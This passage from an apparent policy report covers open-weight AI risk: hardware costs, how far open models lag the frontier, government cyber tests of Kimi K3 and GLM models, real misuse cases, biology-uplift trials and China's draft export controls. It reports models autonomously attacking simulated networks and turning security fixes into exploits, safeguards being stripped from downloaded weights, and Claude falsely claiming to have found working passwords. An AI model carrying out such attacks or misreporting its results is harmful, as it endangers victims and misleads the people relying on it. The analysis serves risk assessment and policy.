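Cloud companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight. Moonshot's published file would fit on one B300 server, with about 0.7 terabytes to spare, or on three H800 servers. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each H800 in 2024, 24 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $2,300 for a weekend. Newer chips cost more to rent, but eight B300s would cost the same in total at $6 an hour each. Buying such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so few individuals could own the hardware for K3, but many could afford to rent it for a few days.

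Renting hardware also works well. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 chips (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Paying a company that already hosts the model is much cheaper than renting chips, because the host spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some prices. One long attempt at a simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could pay a host for a whole attempt with GLM-5.2 for the price of one hour on 24 rented chips. But the host could see the requests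 and close the account.

A person could also run a huge model slowly in a server's ordinary memory, as hobbyists have done with DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so at 4 bits per parameter the server must read 52 gigabytes per token. A server that reads 500 gigabytes a second from memory could generate at most about ten tokens a second. That is fast enough for a conversation, but an agent that had to generate ten million tokens would need more than eleven days.

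Much smaller models run on a personal computer. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a good laptop or a gaming graphics card. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that models of this kind matched the frontier's test performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). If that is still true, a laptop owner at the end of 2026 can privately run a model that does about as well on tests as the best models of late 2025.

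### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months so far that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the available open model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests, then measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. They counted a closed model as clearly better if it scored higher in more than 95% of recalculations, each based on a random resample of the test results.

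The estimated lag of open models depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). By scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But a two-point difference could be noise, so Epoch's method may treat K2.6 as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

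Epoch thinks the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often use outside hosts, which may run open models badly and make them look worse than they are.

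AISI looked only at cybersecurity. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had the models attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the networks, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up in this field.

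Other groups have made their own estimates. Lyptus Research measured models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 using a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's figure for the same model. The most recent estimate, in AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

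| Estimate | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Not limited to one field | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

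A lag of four to seven months is a fair summary, although CAISI and Barry disagree about the same model. The averages also don't show sudden jumps. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which improved unusually fast at hacking in April 2026.

These estimates measure how long companies take to catch up, not how long an ordinary criminal has to wait. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI blocks many hacking requests. For someone those companies would refuse, the open model may be the first with that ability they can use freely.

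### What government testers found

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

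One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt cost $50, he would spend about $500 per success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. On a well-defended network, someone would probably notice some of the nine failures. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once somebody gave it initial access.

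K3 did worse when the testers asked it to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that outcome for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards, so refusals mostly affect people who use a hosted version.

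CAISI also put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2. It answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions but don't measure how useful the answers would be.

### From a security fix to a working attack

The best public evidence of what a small group could do with open weights comes from tests on security fixes. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a fix is often visible before users receive the update. Someone who understands the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet, which used to take rare expertise.

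In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Anthropic had earlier given 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built eight working attacks from them without human help. So within months, people could download a model with some of the same ability and use it without Anthropic's permission.

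Someone with a working attack still has to reach victims, avoid detection and find a way to profit. Firefox's developers can also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending out the update, which other organisations would find harder. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. He was answering Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argued that the AI systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more.

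Judging by other tests, GLM-5.3 seems close to the best models at writing a single attack but much weaker at carrying out a long operation. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic got working attacks from it in 12% of attempts, almost as often as from Mythos (14%). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test.

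In tests of finding flaws in open-source code, the model drew on code it had reconstructed from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Its scores on well-known software may therefore exaggerate how well it would do on a company's private code.

The Israeli firm A Security avoided this problem by building new web applications and planting 14 flaws in each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, more than GLM-5.3 or any of the five closed models. It cost $0.81 per flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models. The firm did not test any of Anthropic's models. Its experts had built the system of agents that directed the work, and a beginner with the same weights would have to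 build or find a similar one.

In his July Interconnects article on K3, Lambert argued that the risks were exaggerated and that even an open release of Mythos itself would have done "relatively minor" harm. He admitted that there were few public tests, and he still wanted closed companies to have the strongest models several months before anyone published similar weights. Epoch's Firefox result makes it harder to defend his claim that the risks were exaggerated, at least for software that people are slow to update. However, Epoch showed that the attacks worked without showing that anyone had used them.

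### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if a skilled, well-funded group trained it for harm. Its researchers trained one version to be as good as possible at biology tasks relevant to weapons, with access to web search, and another for hacking competitions.

OpenAI compared the versions of gpt-oss that had been given extra training with o3, one of its own closed models, and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, gpt-oss was slightly better than the existing open models on some tests, but usually another open model came close. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could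 already do, and published the weights.

This was a more demanding test than asking the finished assistant dangerous questions, because it allowed for what outsiders might do after downloading the model. But OpenAI had a product to release, and it designed the tests and set the risk level itself. The researchers also measured answers and competition results, not whether anyone could carry out an attack. A year later, the comparison with o3 is mostly outdated. K2.6 scores more than four points above o3 on Epoch's index, and Z.ai and Moonshot have released stronger models since.

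### What people have done with open and closed models

Criminals and spies have used both kinds of model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that attackers had emailed to government officials. The malware used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for searching the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The attackers did not run Qwen themselves, but accessed it through Hugging Face's hosted service. A competent programmer could have written such simple commands without AI.

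A month later, the security company ESET announced it had found the first ransomware powered by AI, which used the smaller gpt-oss model. It turned out to be an experiment rather than a crime. Researchers at New York University had built it and shown that such a program could work.

The best-documented cases from 2025 involve a closed model. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and help extort money from them. In November, it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, a figure that *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* repeats. The group got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

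In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used xAI's Grok on the social network X to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature after several governments objected. Nobody could restrict the open image models that Kapoor and colleagues described in the same way.

Public evidence about GLM-5.2 mostly concerns hackers' interest in it. In June 2026, a security consultant told Axios that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions make attempts likely, but they do not show that any succeeded.

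The Claude cases show that a closed service with safeguards and monitoring can still help serious attackers, so some of the harm that people attribute to open weights could happen without them. The cases do not show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic discovered the misuse because it can inspect conversations on its service, while an attack assisted by a model on a private server may look like any other attack.

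### How much AI helps beginners in biology

AI models have beaten experts with doctorates on open-ended biology questions since 2024, by up to 60% according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also found that beginners with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

But making a virus also takes practical skill, and a randomised trial published in February 2026 found much less benefit in the laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to spend eight weeks on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.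 The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically clear either.

The trial used closed models, but its results are also relevant to open ones. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so beginners with open weights had access to roughly the same general ability. However, the index doesn't measure how well models give laboratory advice. The strongest open models of late 2026 are also considerably better than K2.6.

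A small improvement at each step could still matter. If someone has a 50% chance of success at each of five independent steps, their chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance more than doubles to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, although a trial of this size could easily miss the difference.

A model cannot remove all the other obstacles to a biological attack. The attacker needs a laboratory, equipment, living cells and genetic material, and many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what their customers order. He also has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, which often depends on experience that is hard to put into words. A cyberattacker needs far less. He can rent a computer, practise on free software and try again within minutes. This is the main reason to expect the first large-scale harm from open weights to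 come from cyberattacks rather than biological attacks.

Skill still matters in cybersecurity, too. Professionals designed the agents in A Security's test, and Epoch's researchers knew which fixes to study. Open weights probably help experts like these most, along with moderately skilled criminals who can follow instructions and repair a broken script. Complete beginners would struggle to set up a huge model on a rented server, though they could download a tool once someone else had built it.

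### What would show that the added risk is large

Researchers could measure marginal risk in a trial where volunteers each attack a simulated network with real defenders. All of them would have the internet and ordinary hacking tools. One group would have nothing else, a second would also have a closed model with its usual safeguards, and a third would have an open model without safeguards. If 5% succeeded with ordinary tools, 10% with the closed model and 30% with the open one, open weights would have added 20 percentage points over the closed model. If the closed and open groups did equally well, restricting weights would achieve little.

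The same design would work for harmless laboratory tasks, but the groups would have to be large. With about 75 people per group, as in the Active Site trial, researchers would probably notice if AI raised the success rate from 5% to 20%. They would need about 430 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10% equally reliably. The existing result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a doubling.

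Security companies could also measure how soon criminals attack a software flaw after its fix becomes public. If attacks start coming sooner, the lag between closed and open models would help them find the cause. Suppose a closed model becomes able to turn fixes into attacks in April, and an open model does in October. If attacks speed up in April, criminals are probably getting what they need from closed services. If they speed up only in October, and mainly on the kinds of software that the open model is good at attacking, open weights are the more likely cause.

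## How governments and laboratories now decide what to release

Nobody has yet run trials large enough to measure how much open weights help attackers, but governments and companies still have to decide whether and how to release the next model. Researchers want it released with its code and data. Trade officials want foreigners to use it, and security officials may not want anyone to download it. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed rules that try to accommodate all three groups.

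### China's draft of 16 October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of export controls that they have maintained since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The additions include 23 AI technologies, of which six would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

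The Chinese government has used the catalogue in disputes over technology before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). More recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. According to ChinaTalk (2026), other countries depend on China for these industries, and Beijing now sees AI models in the same way.

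Officials began preparing the AI rules in the first half of 2026, according to a state-media account summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). They consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two lawyers who compared the proposal with a version from several months earlier said officials had updated some of the AI entries and accepted several company suggestions. This fits July reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting weights.

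The prohibited technologies include AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems, and advanced agents for military or core government use. Companies also could not export models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category of data.

The most important entry for open release is on the restricted list. It covers the "core technology" of leading models, which means their weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture, along with methods for training them or running them faster. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of these tests:

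- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure when the company exports it

No Chinese model had met the computing test by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations as

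6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model with 104 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would reach 10²⁶ only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Mixture-of-experts models need little computation for their size, so the test on total parameters is much more likely to affect Chinese companies. In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Alibaba has said it will build models with five to ten trillion. A company could avoid the test by keeping its models to 1.9 trillion parameters.

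The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It refers to "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but names none of them. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a particular skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A model's position often differs between these rankings, and a cheap model could reach the top ten for use without being especially capable.

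### Kimi K3 and a model that fits on a laptop

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. But Moonshot published the weights in July, and the draft does not cover technology that is already public. People abroad can therefore keep copying and using K3. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner any covered technology it has kept private, such as K3's training code or an important checkpoint.

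Once the rules took effect, Moonshot would need a licence before publishing a similar model. The ministries propose an "automatic" licence for open-source releases of restricted technology. They do not make clear whether publishing a model's weights is enough to count as open source, but Chinese official usage suggests it is. 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), an article on the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, calls K3 the world's largest open-source model, although Moonshot withheld its training data.

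Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with eight billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the amount of text Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models. The training would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the threshold, and the model would be far too small to meet the size test. The company could normally publish it without a licence, unless the model ranked in a top-ten list, perhaps for worldwide use or training efficiency.

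The company would also have to consider what was in those 36 trillion tokens. China's internet regulator defines "important data" broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The ministries want to restrict models trained on such data, but commentators disagree about which models that would cover.

According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, a model is controlled only if it was trained on important data and also has two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, treats important data as a separate reason for control that could apply to a model of any size, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal agrees. Under the law firms' reading, a hospital model with eight billion parameters might need a licence because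 of its training data, while under Bloomberg's it would not. The law firms are probably right, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal also describes exceptions that apply only to the entry on important data.

One exception covers models for which important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material. For the imaginary company, that would be up to 36 billion tokens. The company would also have to show that the data had not substantially improved research into core technologies in the field, that it had taken security precautions and that the model did not reproduce the data. The other exception covers important data that anyone can obtain legally. Neither would exempt K3, because its size alone makes it subject to control, whatever data Moonshot used to train it.

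### Why the draft favours selling access

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's answers to questions about a draft that would add artificial intelligence and other technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The ministry says the main consideration is whether restricted technology moves out of China. When a customer in Brazil sends a question to a model in Beijing, only the answer leaves China, but a customer who obtained the weights would have the technology itself.

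| How people abroad get a restricted model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or online service | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
| As newly published open weights | An automatic licence |
| As unpublished weights on a customer's servers abroad | An ordinary licence |
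| As a copy of weights that are already public | No export licence |

Under China's proposed export controls, a company that sells access to its models from China could offer a new one abroad without asking the commerce ministry. To publish the weights, it would have to apply for a licence and risk a delay. Selling access also suits a government that wants influence, because the service can be cut off at any time, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also describes the draft as treating model weights differently from the products and services that companies build on them.

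The ministry denies wanting to discourage open release. It says automatic licences will let companies export almost as soon as they file their paperwork. It also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would let Beijing reward friendly countries without withdrawing anything from the rest. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, accuses foreign media of exaggerating the controls and ignoring what companies can still export freely.

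The draft's effect will depend on how automatic the licences are. Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, but warns that they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one. In 2025 the commerce ministry badly disrupted supplies of rare earths by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

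A wait of ten working days would hardly affect a researcher who plans to study a model for a year, but it would matter more to a company that had promised customers a release date. A refusal would affect both. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. If a model's hacking ability put it on the prohibited list, its developer could not publish its weights.

Chinese companies also have practical reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. A company needs a licence to run an unpublished model on rented servers abroad, because doing so moves the weights out of China. To sell access without a licence, it needs enough chips in China, which Moonshot did not have when it launched K3.

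The draft would also affect companies outside China that host Chinese models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Colville's warning that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. Indian companies that already run DeepSeek or Qwen models could keep using them, but would be less certain of getting the next version.

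### What is already in force

One part of the ministries' announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies, and to register exports already under way. This applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese government later had the deal reversed.

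Registration tells the government about an export but is not a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of something a company must register. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which officials required registration while a revision of the catalogue was still a draft, and believes the officials are collecting information to decide what the final rules should cover.

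DeepSeek provided an early test on 20 October, when it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently. Colville argues that the draft might cover DeepInfer even though it is not a model. The draft restricts methods for running leading models faster, and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. Two days later, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The report did not name the technologies and was meant to reassure people, but it suggests that registration took less than a week.

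Moonshot presumably had to register its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it is as large as K3, but the company still published the weights by the date it had promised.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, but the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (3 December 2026) still describes the changes as a proposal. Until the ministries finish revising the catalogue, companies must register but do not need the new licences. That gives a company with a very large model a reason to publish it soon, since weights already public would stay outside the controls.

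### The American position

China's computing threshold comes from American policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 his administration proposed licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The proposal exempted published weights, partly because a licence cannot control what anyone can download. The Trump administration revoked the executive order that month and withdrew the export rule in May. California still uses the 10²⁶ figure in SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

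American export regulations generally do not apply to technology that its owner has published for anyone to use. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public, but it would require the developer of a restricted model to get a licence before first publishing it. Meta needed no such licence for Muse Spark Open, nor did Amazon for Ergo.

The strictest American action of 2026 concerned closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, Shivam reports. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen, listed the order's withdrawal on 6 July.

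American officials have fewer options when a model is Chinese and open. The White House set out a framework for testing AI models in August 2026, but no American test can stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. American testers can download a Chinese model and warn people about it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and can sometimes examine one before release with its developer's help. The government could also stop American companies from using or hosting Chinese models, but, as Amodei pointed out, those companies are not the likely attackers.

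In July some officials reportedly considered banning Chinese open models. American companies were evidently still free to use them in November, when the two House committees described how Airbnb and DoorDash were using them. Since early 2025, some government agencies and states have adopted a much narrower ban, barring DeepSeek's app from official devices. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is still a proposal and has not changed what developers may publish. For now, American developers mostly decide for themselves what to release.

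### Compromises between publishing and withholding

Most of the proposed compromises change when a developer releases a model, who gets it, or which parts they get. The table compares how each would affect the four aims.

| Compromise | Research | Reputation | Influence abroad | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Everyone gets the weights, but of an older model | Less attention than for a new model | Some users will have chosen another model | Defenders get time to prepare, but nobody can recall the weights later |
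| Testing first | Full access to models that pass | Little loss if testing is quick | Little loss if testing is quick | Developers can stop a dangerous release, if the tests detect the danger |
| Techniques without weights | Others can copy the method but not examine the model | Strong among researchers | Very few direct users | Individuals cannot run the model, but competitors catch up sooner |
| Trusted access | Approved researchers can examine the model | Mostly limited to those researchers | Very few users, perhaps some goodwill | The developer keeps control unless the weights leak |
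| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Later but predictable access | Depends on how old the models are | A steady supply of open models | Companies could agree to wait, but outsiders need not |

Developers have already tried delayed release. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as its best model of the previous year.

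The right delay depends on how soon someone else would publish an equally capable open model. Suppose that would take six months. If the leading company publishes its weights after four, researchers get this level of ability two months earlier than they otherwise would, and so do attackers. Defenders have had four months to use the closed version to find and fix flaws. If the company waits a year, it adds very little risk, but researchers will already have had something as good for six months. In general, the head start for researchers and attackers alike is

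time until an equivalent open model − the company's delay

or zero if the company waits longer than its competitors take. A delay cannot give researchers a head start without giving attackers the same one. Its main advantage is that it gives defenders time, which helps mostly against cyberattacks. With the best open models four to seven months behind, a delay of a few months would keep most of the benefits for research. Deciding on the delay is harder after a sudden jump in ability, because nobody knows how long competitors will take to catch up.

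Testing a model before release sacrifices the fewest benefits of openness when the model turns out to be safe enough. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and CAISI and AISI tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. But a test affects the decision only if someone has said in advance which result would prevent the release. Otherwise, a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can usually find a reason to publish it. Testers also need to train the model to perform harmful tasks before they test it, as OpenAI did.

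A developer whose model fails a pre-release check can still weaken its dangerous abilities and then release it. Moonshot took this step voluntarily with K3.1 Pro. Researchers and foreign customers still get most of the model's abilities, but outsiders cannot easily check in advance how much of the weakened abilities someone could restore with further training.

Publishing techniques without weights would preserve the kind of exchange that led from latent attention to Kimi K2. Laboratories with enough chips would learn almost as much as they do now, and the researchers who publish would still get credit. But few of the 258 papers in the CSET study would have been possible without the weights. Universities would lose more than rich companies would, because the companies could afford to train their own versions.

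This compromise also fails to answer Bostrom's objection, because a good paper shortens the leader's head start even without the weights. It suits people who mainly fear misuse by individuals. In China, a company might need a licence to publish the paper, because the draft lists architecture and training methods as core technology alongside weights.

Trusted access can take two forms. The developer can send the weights to approved researchers, as Meta did with the first Llama, but one careless or rebellious recipient can then make them public. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers run experiments there, where they could examine and modify the model without taking a copy away. That would allow much more research than a chat service does, though setting it up would take the developer time and computing power.

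Whoever decides which researchers get access has a lot of power. A company could turn down those most likely to embarrass it, and academics in poorer countries might struggle to get in. Letting an independent body choose would help the company's critics but add paperwork. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix software flaws. A hospital outside the programme would have to rely on software suppliers inside it, or wait for a comparable open model.

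The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, has proposed giving laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for releasing models on a schedule. American companies that agree with competitors to hold back a product risk being sued for restricting competition, even if they do it for safety. With protection, they could agree on a common delay, so none would lose customers by waiting alone. The public would eventually get weights that the companies might otherwise never release.

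In return, the public would give up some competition. Companies allowed to discuss when to release models might also discuss prices, so the protection would have to be narrow. The release schedule would also need an exception for models that fail a safety test, since companies would otherwise have to publish dangerous models. The exception would have to be strict enough that companies couldn't use it to postpone every release.

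An agreement by American companies to publish their models' weights after a delay would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. If the delay were a year and the Chinese companies reached the same ability in six months, foreign users would have a good Chinese model for half a year before the American weights arrived. A three-month delay would give American models a better chance abroad, but defenders would have only three months to prepare, and the American companies would have much less time to earn back what they had spent.
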